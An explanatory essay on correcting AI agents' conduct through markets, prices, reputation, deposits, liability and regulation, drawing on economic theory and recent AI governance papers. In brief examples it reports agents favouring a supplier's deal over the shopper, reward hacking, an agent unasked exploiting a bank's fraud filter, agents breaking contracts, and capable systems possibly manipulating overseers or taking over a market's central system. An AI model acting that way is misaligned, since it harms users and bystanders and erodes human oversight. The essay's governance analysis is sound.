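# Correcting the conduct of AI agents through markets and incentives

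## How an agent's objective is set, and what it means to correct its conduct

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as buying goods, posting messages or running code, with little step-by-step supervision. A developer trains it toward one objective, and other people then use it in settings the developer did not foresee. Some of its conduct there turns out to be harmful or merely unwanted, and somebody has to correct it after release. Some economists and computer scientists would rely on markets, where a firm loses customers, reputation or money it has put down as a deposit if its agent behaves badly. Others want an authority to set rules in advance. A third group would have government set the goal and leave private parties, such as insurers and auditors, to secure compliance. They disagree about which arrangement works faster and whether prices and penalties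 can supply the part of the objective that training left out.

Long before AI agents existed, economists and lawyers studied how to get one person to act in another's interest, and how a regulator can steer firms it cannot fully observe. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied contract theory to AI. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that works a web browser by typing and clicking, and attention moved to whole economies of such systems. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, asked what happens to prices and bargaining when software does the buying, while *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) described "sandbox" markets in which agents trade with one another. A workshop in July 2026 was devoted to using incentives for alignment, the match between what an AI system does and what people want. *Mechanism Design for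 Alignment and Control* (2026) followed with a formal theory. It treats an agent's behaviour as a by-product of training that nobody chose outright, and asks how incentives could shape it from outside, much as an auctioneer raises revenue without knowing how a bidder's brain works.

### What an agent is and who stands behind it

The agents in question are built around a large language model, which by itself takes in text and produces text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, explains that a program called the harness turns the model into an agent by running a loop. The model plans the next step, the harness carries it out (it sends the e-mail, or queries the airline's website), the result comes back to the model as new text, and the loop starts again. Further software adds tools and memory. An agent's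 conduct therefore depends on all these parts, though training shaped only the model.

The developer trains the model, the deployer puts the agent to work and sets its instructions and permissions, and the principal is the person or firm the agent acts for. One party may fill two of these roles, as when an airline deploys an agent to answer its own customers, or when an enthusiast runs OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a home computer.

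When the roles fall to different parties, their interests can diverge. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company that supplies the agent has a deal with that seller. The shopper paid less than the limit and may never learn of the lower price. The agent did what its deployer intended, so the deployer may see nothing to correct, while the shopper might object if they knew.

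### An objective set twice

In the usual training sequence, which Riedl and Desai describe, the developer first trains the model on a huge body of text until it predicts the next word well. This makes the model fluent but gives it no particular standard of conduct. The developer then fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on narrower material, first with examples of good answers and then with scores that reward some answers over others. The scores often come from a second model, which the developer has trained on the judgements of people who compared pairs of answers and marked the better one. Some developers also grade answers against a list of written principles, and for tasks such as coding, where a program can check the result, they can reward success directly. Training produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The *development-time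 objective* consists of what training rewards and the developer's written rules.

An agent's objective is set a second time when it is put to use. The deployer writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that users generally do not see, and the principal adds a task. Somebody also decides which accounts the agent may open and how much it may spend. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) lists what can still be controlled at this stage: access to tools, outside systems, communication channels, computing power and transactions, and deployment itself. Payoffs also steer an agent. For example, an agent told to maximise a shop's profit is guided by what the shop's customers will pay for. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) examines the case in which such an agent goes on learning as it trades, so that the market's payoff rule becomes its training reward. These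 instructions, permissions and payoffs make up the agent's *deployment-time objective*.

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for collective control over the resources on which deployed agents run, separates the problem of aligning an agent's objective from the problem of governing its deployment, that is, deciding who may operate it, for how long, at what scale and with whose money. Solving one problem does not solve the other, because even a very well-trained agent can do damage if it is given a bad instruction. A careful deployer can also prevent a mediocre agent from doing damage by giving it very few tasks.

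No one, including the developer, knows the development-time objective exactly. Hadfield and Koh point out that although agents are optimisers, nobody can be sure what they optimise. They cite a model that researchers fine-tuned to write security flaws into code. The model did so, but it also recommended that a user in a troubled marriage try hiring an assassin, which it had not done before the fine-tuning.

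A gap can also arise in everyday use. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) imagines a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. Suppose, for illustration, that the cheapest ticket costs $1,100 and has a 29-hour wait between flights, while a $1,160 ticket has a two-hour wait. Nearly anyone would pay the extra $60, but the instruction ranks tickets by price alone, so the agent buys the cheaper one, which is non-refundable. Training gave the model a general readiness to follow instructions, and perhaps some tendency to check before doing something odd, but no trainer foresaw this traveller on this route, and an agent that asked about everything would not be worth having. The *specification gap* is the difference between the objective fixed in training and what the people affected want in a particular use. Milder versions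 have already cost people money. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees.

The traveller could add an instruction such as "no layover over six hours", but would then also have to think of airport changes, transit visas and arrivals at three in the morning. Ellis and Huang tested how well people write instructions in a much simpler setting. They had 267 people choose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then write instructions for an agent that would choose for them in 13 similar pairs. An agent given these instructions matched the people's own later choices 71% of the time, while an agent given only their 13 earlier choices matched 74%. The difference is small, and choosing between lotteries is very different from choosing an itinerary. Still, the disadvantage disappeared when an AI wrote the instructions from the same information, so adequate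 instructions existed and people had failed to write them. Participants also did no better than chance, within the precision of the experiment, at picking which agent served them better.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists know this problem well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from the ideal arrangement between a principal and a human agent, the complete contingent contract. This is an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, so that the agent serves the principal in all circumstances by pursuing the reward. In practice, people routinely cannot write one. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

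They compare a contract of this kind to a reward function, the rule that assigns a value to each action in each situation, and argue that the two have gaps for much the same reasons. Neither contract drafters nor reward designers imagine every contingency. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Drafting also takes time and money, so the lawyer or the engineer eventually stops. Contracts also leave out things that matter to the parties but that no court could verify, just as reward functions leave out goals that no known technique can turn into a working reward.

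Sometimes the parties to a contract leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a judge supply the missing term. A developer who releases a model now and plans to revise its rewards after watching it in use makes the same choice. This can be sensible, depending on how much damage accumulates before the revision and who bears it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, better engineering will reduce the mismatch between the reward an agent is given and what its designers want, but won't eliminate it. That leaves the question of what else can correct the agent's conduct.

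When a contract between people leaves something out, other sources often supply the missing term. The paper illustrates this with an example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, but when its owner puts it to use, a vase stands in the path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward covers only the boxes. A woman hired under a contract with exactly the same terms would walk round the vase. She knows that she might have to pay for it, that she might lose the job and find the next one harder to get, and that people would think badly of her; she might also feel ashamed. Courts, social norms and her reputation add an implied term about vases to her contract. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, has worked out some of these implied terms in detail. Riedl and Desai explain that someone told to send a document overnight may choose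 any reasonable courier, since the law implies the authority to do so, but an agent who spends $150 against a limit of $100 may have to cover the extra $50.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need outside support of this kind. They would have an agent predict which actions the people around it would condemn, and count the condemnation against those actions. They do not propose writing a community's norms into the machine, because norms vary too much with circumstances. For example, nobody cares about the vase if the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), including Hadfield, extend the argument to language models. They also look to norms, economic arrangements and law for what the reward leaves out.

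But the comparison has a weakness that matters a great deal for any scheme of prices and penalties. The woman with the boxes has a wage, a reputation and a future to lose, while an AI agent by default has none of these. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that penalties imposed from outside seem hard to carry over to AI. Reid and colleagues observe that an agent faces no real consequences for breaking an organisation's standards of conduct, and that its identity is transient, so the threat of dismissal does not deter it. Some early evidence supports this view. In tests of contracting between agents, *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that current language models left contingencies out of the contracts they negotiated and then broke the contracts when it was convenient. The paper concludes that an economy of agents will need real institutional incentives, but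 this leaves open whom those incentives should act on.

### Four routes by which conduct changes

If a court fines the company behind an agent, the fine itself doesn't change the model's weights, and every copy of the agent will handle the next request as it would have before. A fine, a bad review or a lost customer corrects an agent's conduct only if it leads to a further change. This can happen in four ways: the agent adapts within its context, the deployer changes the agent's instructions or replaces it, the developer retrains the model, or an authority changes the rules.

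An agent's context is the text the model has in front of it, including its instructions, incoming messages and the results of its earlier actions. If that text contains notice of a penalty or the balance of a shrinking deposit, the model may act differently even though its weights haven't changed. This adaptation could be very quick because no human has to intervene, but it is also uncertain. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proves within a formal model that an incentive has no effect if it never enters the agent's decision problem. Only experiments can show how agents respond to penalties that do enter it. The adaptation also disappears with the context unless the agent's memory preserves it.

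A deployer has blunter tools. The firm that runs the travel agent can add a line about layovers to the system prompt, remove the agent's ability to buy non-refundable tickets, or switch to another supplier's agent. Each of these protects every traveller the firm serves, but not the customers of a rival firm whose agent runs on the same model. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, notes that terminating an agent in a high-stakes role may cause heavy economic losses.

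Retraining changes the model's weights, so it can affect every deployer who adopts the new version. It takes more work for the developer than editing a prompt does for a deployer, because someone has to turn the complaint into examples or rewards and then check the result. Training aimed at one behaviour can also change others that nobody was considering, as happened with the model that was trained on insecure code and then produced answers about assassins.

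The last route is a top-down rule set by an authority, which may be a legislature, a regulator or the operator of a platform. Like a fine, such a rule does not itself change the agent's weights. It either requires developers and deployers to act or restricts what the agent can do regardless of its weights, as when a marketplace suspends an agent from trading.

A penalty for an agent's conduct is therefore mostly a penalty on the people and firms behind it. *Governing AI Agents* cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who point out that a legal penalty deters a robot only if somebody has encoded its cost in the algorithm. The paper adds that much of the harm agents do comes from incompetence rather than motive. An agent that misstates a company's refund policy gains nothing from the error, and the threat of a penalty won't teach it the policy. But the company can respond to that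 threat by testing the agent more thoroughly or by no longer using it for that job.

### When a penalty deters, and what delay costs

For a party that does weigh costs against gains, the economics of law enforcement offers a simple condition. Let *g* be what the party gains from the misconduct, *p* the chance that someone detects it and imposes the sanction, and *S* the size of the sanction. The misconduct has an expected payoff of *g* − *p* × *S*, and the sanction deters when that payoff is negative, which is to say when

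*p* × *S* > *g*.

If the gain is 100 and the chance of detection is one in five, the fine *S* must exceed 100 / 0.2 = 500. If the chance of detection falls to one in twenty, *S* must exceed 2,000. A fine slightly larger than the gain is enough only if detection is certain.

The condition assumes a party that is indifferent to risk and able to pay. A firm with assets of 300 cannot pay a sanction of 500, so at *p* = 0.2 it can expect to lose at most 60, and misconduct that brings in 100 is still profitable. The gain and the sanction must also fall on the same party. If the deployer keeps the gain and the developer pays the fine, the deployer has no reason to stop. Where harm comes from carelessness, *g* is the money the firm saves by not testing or monitoring its agent, and the expected sanction must exceed that saving.

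Deterrence bears on whether harmful conduct starts. Once it has started, its cost depends on how long it lasts. The *correction delay* is the time from the first harmful act to the end of the conduct, and it has three parts: someone has to detect the harm, someone has to decide what to do, and someone has to do it. If harm accrues at a steady rate,

harm before correction = harm per hour × correction delay.

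If an agent performs 200 actions an hour and 1% of them cause $50 of harm each, it causes $100 of harm an hour. The total is $7,200 if correction takes three days (72 hours) and $438,000 if it takes six months (about 4,380 hours), even though the agent is no worse in the second case. Detection appears in both formulas, so better monitoring has two benefits. It raises *p*, which lowers the sanction needed to deter, and it shortens the delay.

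The example counts one agent, but deployers rarely run just one. Reid and colleagues stress that many instances can run from a single specification, so one flaw appears in all of them, and that a failure can cascade through a system faster than a human can intervene. A thousand copies of the agent above would do $7.2 million of harm in the same three days. The formula also applies only when harm comes in small amounts that can be measured in money. If a single act does irreversible damage, any later correction comes too late. The proposal in *Resourced Authority* uses prediction markets, but it relies on an external safety limit, rather than those markets, to deal with catastrophic and irreversible harm.

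## The case for markets: competition, prices and reputation

Supporters of markets make two claims about AI agents, and *Virtual Agent Economies* makes both. It argues that regulating agents through markets allows a rapid response to unwanted behaviour and bridges the gap between the objective set in development and the one that applies in deployment. The paper tests neither claim. But economists have made similar arguments about mines, farms and factories since the 1940s, and the modern proposals borrow heavily from those arguments.

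### Knowledge, prices and bargains

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) asks whether one authority should plan an economy or many people should each plan their own part. Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, which a panel of well-chosen experts would lack even if it held the best scientific knowledge. For example, a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty cargo steamers has to know which ship has room this week, and that knowledge is worthless by next week. A central board can't gather such facts as statistics, because statistics lump together things that may differ in ways that matter for the decision. Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, so he wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who knows of the change directly.

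That person still needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek used the example of tin to show how little. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Firms that use tin then use less of it or switch to substitutes, which become more expensive too. Tens of thousands of people economise without being ordered to, though hardly any of them know what happened.

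The developer of an AI agent is in much the same position as Hayek's central board. It trains one model for a huge variety of uses, and it can't know that the traveller flying to Washington would gladly pay a little more for a shorter wait. If travellers' purchases and cancellations affect what the deployer earns, what travellers know about their own preferences can influence the agent's conduct without anyone having to write it down first. Hayek's exception for scientific knowledge also applies, because customers' purchases won't show whether a model could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen.

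Prices can do this only for things that people buy and sell. Smoke from a factory has no price, so the owner has no reason to reduce it. Economists who followed Arthur Pigou would tax the smoke or make the owner liable for the damage. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that such harm is reciprocal, because protecting the neighbours from the smoke harms the factory, so someone has to find out which harm is more serious. He argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would settle that between themselves.

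In Ronald Coase's example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land and destroy part of the crop, which sells for $1 a ton. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three destroy 6, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the rancher is legally liable, keeping that steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and keeping it means forgoing that $3. Either way, he keeps the steer only if its meat is worth more than $3 plus his other costs. A fourth steer would raise the damage to $10 a year, so a fence costing $9 a year would then be cheaper. The liability rule affects which man ends up richer but not the size of the herd.

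The bargain can't begin until the law has settled who holds the right. Coase also called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic", because people have to find the other party, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Economists call the costs of these steps *transaction costs*. When smoke drifts over a whole town, these costs can easily exceed the gain from a deal, and Coase accepted that government regulation might then do better.

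### Cheap bargaining between agents

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that AI agents could remove most of these costs. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having a personal agent that knows their preferences in detail and constantly negotiates with other people's agents. A deal that needs $10,000 of legal work today might then need a few pennies' worth of computing.

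Suppose a child on your street has asthma, and the parents' agent posts a fee for any diesel truck that enters. A delivery company's agent compares the fee with the cost of a detour, then either pays or sends the truck another way. If a neighbour goes into labour and needs the fastest road to the hospital, all the agents on the route drop their prices at once, whereas a ban on traffic would stop the neighbour as well as the truck.

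Krier also addresses Coase's problem of bargaining among large numbers of people. The agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting a factory's extra emissions. A single resident might still hold out for an absurd sum, so when a group of homeowners faces a developer, he proposes that each privately enter the least they would accept and that software combine these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He says that overstating your minimum can only prevent the deal, since everyone receives the same price. That depends on how the software sets the price, because if it has to satisfy the most reluctant owner, that owner can raise the payment by overstating. Krier also proposes a periodic tax on the value that owners claim for their property, which makes it expensive to keep overstating it.

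Krier would keep the state but turn it from a "central planner" into a "framework guarantor". If the delivery company refused to pay the fee, a court would have to make it pay. Voters and legislators would have to decide whether residents start with a right to clean air or truckers with a right to pass, and the state might have to buy agents for people who can't afford them. Bargaining can't prevent some harms, such as an attack by someone who means to release a pathogen, so the law must forbid outright whatever could cause a catastrophe. Each provider would set its own terms of service within the law, and the agent would serve its user within those terms.

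Readers who replied to the essay on the website of its publisher, the Cosmos Institute, found several weak points. One asked how contracts would be enforced, since the owner of a more powerful agent might cheat any payment system, and a world of contracts for everything could then favour whoever has the best agent. Krier mentions reputation systems and escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed, but these would have to withstand the most capable agent in the market. Another reader pointed out that some transaction costs are useful. The effort of writing a job application shows an employer that the applicant is serious, and that signal disappears when AI can produce a tailored application with no effort.

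In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to lower the costs of searching, contracting and verifying identity, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to read. They leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

### Feedback and delegation

Lynne Kiesling, an economist who has helped to develop markets for household electricity, makes a case that relies less on future technology. She published it in her newsletter, Knowledge Problem, in 2026, a few weeks after AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers, she wrote, evaluate a model once, release it and let it run, whereas a self-correcting system keeps comparing its state with a target and acts to close the gap. She argues that training by reward doesn't supply this correction, because nothing in a system that maximises a score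 corrects it when the score begins to diverge from what people want.

Kiesling's model is transactive energy, which shares power among thermostats, water heaters and car chargers without a central dispatcher. Every few minutes the devices submit bids that reflect their owners' preferences, and a market sets a price. When demand is too high, the price rises and the devices whose owners care least about power at that moment cut back. The GridWise Olympic Peninsula project ran such an auction for a year in more than a hundred households, on a local line whose capacity varied between 500 and 1,500 kilowatts. Kiesling reports that households on the real-time price saved 27% on their bills and cut their peak demand by 15 to 17%, while the line stayed within its limit.

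A year-long trial in real homes is better evidence than most proposals in this field have. But the market was correcting congestion, which a meter can measure, unlike a leak of private data. Engineers had also programmed the devices to respond to price. One of Kiesling's readers objected that an auction every five minutes is far too slow to stop software that can combine two permitted tools and steal a database in microseconds. Kiesling herself thinks that price feedback is insufficient unless somebody has the authority to change the market's rules when conditions change. In an electricity market, the system operator has that authority.

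In an earlier post on Knowledge Problem, Kiesling, Brennan McDavid and David Chassin argue that delegating to agents moves Hayek's problem of dispersed knowledge into the relationship between a person and an agent, rather than solving it. For example, a family tells its agent to keep the house comfortable, charge the car and hold down the bill. Some of what the family knows goes into those settings, and the model infers some more. The rest comes out only when they see what the agent has done and object that they meant something else. People discover their preferences partly by looking at results, so correction has to continue for as long as the agent is in use.

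The family also has to trust the agent, since it saves them no effort if they have to check its every decision. Kiesling would treat trust as an engineering requirement that designers specify and test, as they do safety. Designers would provide records the family can inspect, a way to override the agent and a safe mode for when things go wrong. Market correction needs these features too, because a customer can't punish conduct she can't see.

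### Customers who leave

In the simplest market mechanism, a user notices that an agent serves her badly and moves to a competitor. The deployer loses her fees, and if enough other users leave, it rewrites the agent's instructions or buys a different model. If it buys a different model, the original model's developer also loses money and has a reason to retrain. Krier expects this to happen quickly. He argues that as the cost of switching falls towards zero, users will identify "parasitic agents" and abandon them, and that nobody wants an agent that games its own measure of success.

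Some people extend this argument to the alignment problem as a whole. They argue that a disobedient agent is worth much less to its buyer than an obedient one, so the firms that sell agents will work hard to make them obey. This argument doesn't depend on today's models being obedient. They expect sellers either to solve the problem or to try very hard and visibly fail, in which case the product won't be widely adopted.

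A critic in an online forum replied that disobedience lowers an agent's price only if the user can detect it and soon loses money because of it. Suppose an agent works out how a bank's fraud filter operates and, without being asked, uses that knowledge to get its owner's payments through. The owner sees only that the payments go through, so she is happy to keep the agent, and the bank bears the loss. The critic added that current models are comparatively easy to check because they stay the same between releases, whereas an agent that kept learning could become subtly disobedient after its buyers had come to rely on it.

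The reply seems right but incomplete, and it describes two separate failures. The shopper whose agent paid $450 for an item on sale at $425 loses money but can't see the loss. The owner of the fraudulent agent might not mind even if she could see everything, because the bank bears the cost. Better records and independent comparisons could help the shopper but not the bank. How much buyers notice in practice is an empirical question. Competition for customers corrects how an agent treats them, but it can also reward the agent for passing costs to outsiders.

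### Charges for harm to others

Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction an *externality*, and Pigou's remedy was to charge for it. To apply this to AI agents, the operator of a shared service measures what an agent does, estimates the cost to other people, and bills the agent's principal. The agent then has a reason to do less of the costly activity, provided its principal has told it to count the charge as a cost.

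A natural first use of prices is to reduce congestion. Kiesling describes a simulation in which the researchers Imas and Krishnan gave every market participant an agent. The agents crowded the market so badly that welfare fell by 88%, and they did not develop prices on their own. When the researchers introduced a price, most of the loss disappeared.

A small example shows how a charge does this. Suppose an agent sends requests to a shared database. Its *n*th request is worth 10 − 0.1*n* cents to the principal, so the first is worth 9.9 cents and each further one slightly less. Every request also slows the database for other users, which costs them 4 cents in total. If requests are free, the agent continues until another one is worth nothing:

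10 − 0.1*n* = 0, so *n* = 100.

If the operator charges 4 cents per request, the agent stops when a request is worth only what it costs:

10 − 0.1*n* = 4, so *n* = 60.

The 40 requests it no longer sends were worth 78 cents to the principal and cost the other users 160 cents, so there is a net gain of 82 cents. (The 240 cents in charges only moves from one party to another.)

An operator who knew the agent's formula could have achieved the same result as the charge by setting a limit of 60 requests, but operators don't know such formulas, which differ from one agent to the next. If a hospital's agent has requests worth 20 − 0.1*n* cents, the same charge lets it send 160. A limit of 60 would block 100 requests that were each worth at least the 4 cents of harm they did. This is a simple case of Hayek's argument, since the principal knows what a request is worth and the operator needs to know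 only the harm.

However, the operator needs to know the cost of the delay each request causes other users, and no market reveals it. A rough estimate is still much better than none. If the operator guesses 2 cents instead of 4, the agent sends 80 requests, which loses 21 of the 82 cents that the correct charge would save. Coase's objection also applies. If the other users could avoid the delay for 1 cent per request, say by keeping their own copies of the data, it would be best for them to do so and for the agent to send 90 requests, but a charge fixed at 4 cents would hold it at 60.

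*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a charge of this kind for a database in which agents store text for one another. An agent that fills it with repetitive material makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. The operator would compare each new entry with the existing verified entries, then charge a high fee if it was 95% redundant and a low fee if it was new and verifiable. The paper acknowledges that redundancy is sometimes useful and that each application would need its own way of estimating what information is worth. It also suggests a tiny tax on every interaction between agents, modelled on taxes on financial transactions, because an agent that can send messages for almost nothing may wear down its counterparts by haggling relentlessly.

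### Reputation and deposits

A charge suits harm that comes in small, measurable amounts. Fraud and broken promises are harder to measure, so the proposals rely on reputation instead. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes how this could work with digital certificates that are hard to forge. A marketplace that sees an agent complete a sale properly gives it a signed certificate to keep. The next buyer's agent asks to see the certificate, checks the signature, and goes ahead only if it trusts the marketplace that signed. An agent without certificates loses business or can't enter certain markets, which gives its owner a reason to change its instructions or replace it. Reputation has a wider effect than one customer leaving, because buyers who have never dealt with the agent can use what earlier buyers learned.

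Reputation deters misconduct only if a bad record stays with whoever is responsible for it. An owner who can delete an agent with a bad record and register a new one loses very little, and an owner who can register many agents can have them praise one another. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore give every agent, including those created by other agents, a permanent cryptographic identity in a directory that links it to its owner's verified legal identity. If an agent breached trust, the market would immediately revoke its credentials and freeze its assets. Sellers may still find ways to manipulate the ratings even when identities are secure.

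A new agent has no reputation to lose, but it can put down a deposit. Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring an agent to place a bond in escrow before it accepts a task with serious consequences. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, a program transfers the bond to the injured party or to an insurance pool. Otherwise the money goes back to the owner who supplied it.

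Unlike a fine, a deposit can't go unpaid, because the money is already in the account. If misconduct brings in $100 and the overseer catches one case in five, the deposit must be more than $500, just as a fine would have to be. This costs an honest owner little, since tying up $500 for a week at 5% interest costs about 48 cents. The overseer's errors cost more. If it wrongly condemns one honest task in a hundred, the owner loses an average of $5 per task, about ten times the interest. The scheme therefore depends on the overseer's accuracy, and Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply the AI judges that do this job and protect them against manipulation.

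### Markets that someone designs

None of these authors wants to release agents into an unregulated market. *Virtual Agent Economies* classifies agent economies by whether someone designed them or they emerged by accident, and by how easily events inside them affect the human economy, which it calls permeability. It warns that the present course will probably lead to an accidental and highly permeable economy. It cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading set off a sudden collapse in the stock market. A crash among shopping and negotiating agents could spread to people's savings and jobs in a similar way.

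Its remedy is to partly separate the agent economy from the ordinary one. Agents might trade in their own currency, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a panic in agent markets would mostly stay there. The separation can't be complete, because agents have to affect the outside world to do useful tasks such as booking a hotel. No single firm can bring it about either, because the degree of separation depends on what everyone connects to the agent economy, and each firm has reasons to connect.

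*Distributional AGI Safety* goes into more detail because it addresses a larger danger. It argues that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear in a network of specialised agents that buy one another's skills. Nobody would have built such a system deliberately, and testing each agent separately might not reveal it. The paper therefore proposes controlling the market in which the agents meet. Data and actions would pass only through monitored channels, and people would have to approve steps that affect real systems, though the paper warns that a very capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the people giving approval. Every transaction would go into a ledger that agents could add to but not erase, so that investigators could trace a harm back through a chain of agents to the decision that caused it. Automatic circuit breakers would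 slow or halt trading in an emergency.

Tomašev and colleagues also recognise that an ordinary market may favour careless agents. Safety checks take time and computing power, so a careful agent costs more and answers more slowly than a careless one, and buyers who can't tell them apart will choose the cheaper one. They propose safety certificates, hoping that buyers will pay extra for a certified agent. They admit that this remains difficult because people can't always estimate the risks of a complex task in advance. Market design is only the first of their four layers of defence. The others are minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation that includes legal liability and insurance.

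Much of this market therefore consists of top-down rules. An agent can't negotiate an exemption from registering an owner or using the monitored channels, and the operator can freeze it without negotiating a price. Within these limits, prices and reputation determine which agents prosper and how much they do. Tomašev and colleagues warn that giving anyone this much control is dangerous because a powerful company or collective of agents could take over the central system and use it for its own ends.

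Krier co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety* with four people who also worked on *Virtual Agent Economies*, so much of the current case for designed agent markets comes from a small group at one company. The group presents it as a programme of research. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends supervised trials on narrow tasks, such as running a university campus's energy grid or a city's fleet of delivery vehicles, before any large-scale attempt.

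## The case for rules set in advance

Even Krier, who wants agents to bargain over most things, wants the law to forbid whatever could cause a catastrophe. Supporters of rules set in advance start from the same cases but take the reasoning further. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and a charge works only if someone has estimated the harm in time, whereas a limit can stop the conduct before it harms anyone. But a limit also stops some conduct that would have hurt nobody. Economists have studied when a limit is worth this drawback by comparing regulation with lawsuits and limits with prices.

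### Lawsuits or regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares two ways of reducing accidents. Under liability, whoever causes harm pays the victim afterwards, and the prospect of paying encourages care. Under safety regulation, an authority requires precautions before any harm occurs. Shavell argues that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer.

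Liability works well when firms know more than the authority about the harm their agents might cause. Suppose a program that checks an agent's payments costs $2,000 a year and catches every error. The program is worth buying for a firm whose agent would otherwise make errors that cost other people $10,000 a year, but not for a firm whose agent's errors would cost them $500. If each firm has to pay for its agent's errors, the first will buy the program and the second won't. An authority that can't tell the firms apart has to impose the program on both or on neither.

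No single party has all the relevant knowledge about an AI agent. A shop that rents one knows its own customers, but it doesn't know how the developer trained the model or what the same model has done in other shops. An authority that collects reports from everyone could learn of a rare failure before most deployers encounter it. So this test favours liability for ordinary business mistakes and regulation for hazards that come with the model, provided the reports reach the authority.

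Liability works badly when the injurer can't pay, since people and firms have little reason to prevent harm beyond what they could lose. An enthusiast running OpenClaw at home could do far more damage than he could pay for. Making the agent itself liable wouldn't be enough. Hadfield and Koh consider giving agents legal personhood, as the law does for corporations, but point out that the agents would then need assets in their own name that a court could seize. A rule that requires precautions in advance doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay for the harm.

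An injurer may also never be sued. The shopper whose agent paid $450 instead of $425 wouldn't go to court over $25, even if she found out. If a million shoppers lose the same amount, the deployer and its partners have taken $25 million and may never face a claim. Other victims can't tell whose agent harmed them. Hadfield and Koh note that a firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, and that no comparable system exists for agents. They add that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could not foresee or control, which gives the owner of an unpredictable agent a ready defence.

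Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only when harm occurs, while a regulator has to check even those who are careful. Inspecting every deployment of every agent would be far too expensive. Testing models is cheaper, since thousands of deployers may use one developer's model, but a test can't cover every way they use it.

Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident between private parties, and that direct constraints suit significant hazards to health or the environment. By that reasoning, liability should cover an agent that orders the wrong groceries, and regulation should cover one that could break into a hospital's network. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell also found that neither is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. A required minimum standard restrains firms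 that nobody would sue, and liability gives firms with unusual risks a reason to exceed it.

### Prices or limits

A regulator that acts in advance can still use a price, such as the charge per request in the database example, instead of a limit. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when each is better. He considered a regulator who wants some amount *q* of a good thing, such as clean air, which costs *C*(*q*) to supply and brings benefits *B*(*q*). For AI agents, *q* could be the number of unwanted messages that a firm's agents refrain from sending. *C* is then what the firm loses by holding back, and *B* is what everyone else gains.

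If the regulator knew both the cost and benefit functions, prices and quantities would give the same result. At the best amount, one more unit costs as much as it is worth, and the regulator could either order that amount or pay that cost as the price per unit. But the regulator doesn't know the firm's costs exactly. If it sets a price, the firm supplies less than expected when its costs turn out high and more when they turn out low, whereas an order fixes the amount and lets the cost vary.

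Weitzman found that the expected advantage of a price over an order is

Δ = σ²(*B″* + *C″*) / (2*C″*²).

Here σ² is the variance of marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), which measures how uncertain the regulator is about that cost. *C″* is the slope of marginal cost, or how much more each unit costs than the one before, and is positive. *B″*, the slope of marginal benefit, is negative because each further unit does less good. A price is better when Δ is positive, and an order or a cap when Δ is negative. Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't appear in the formula, because it hurts both methods equally as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs.

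Suppose that marginal cost is equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower than the regulator expects, so that σ² = 4, and that *C″* = 2. Under a price, the firm supplies one unit less when its costs are high and one unit more when they are low. This flexibility reduces its average cost by 1. But the variation in the amount also reduces the average benefit, and the size of that loss depends on *B″*:

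- If *B″* = −1, the loss is 0.5, so Δ = 4 × (−1 + 2) / 8 = 0.5 and a price is better.
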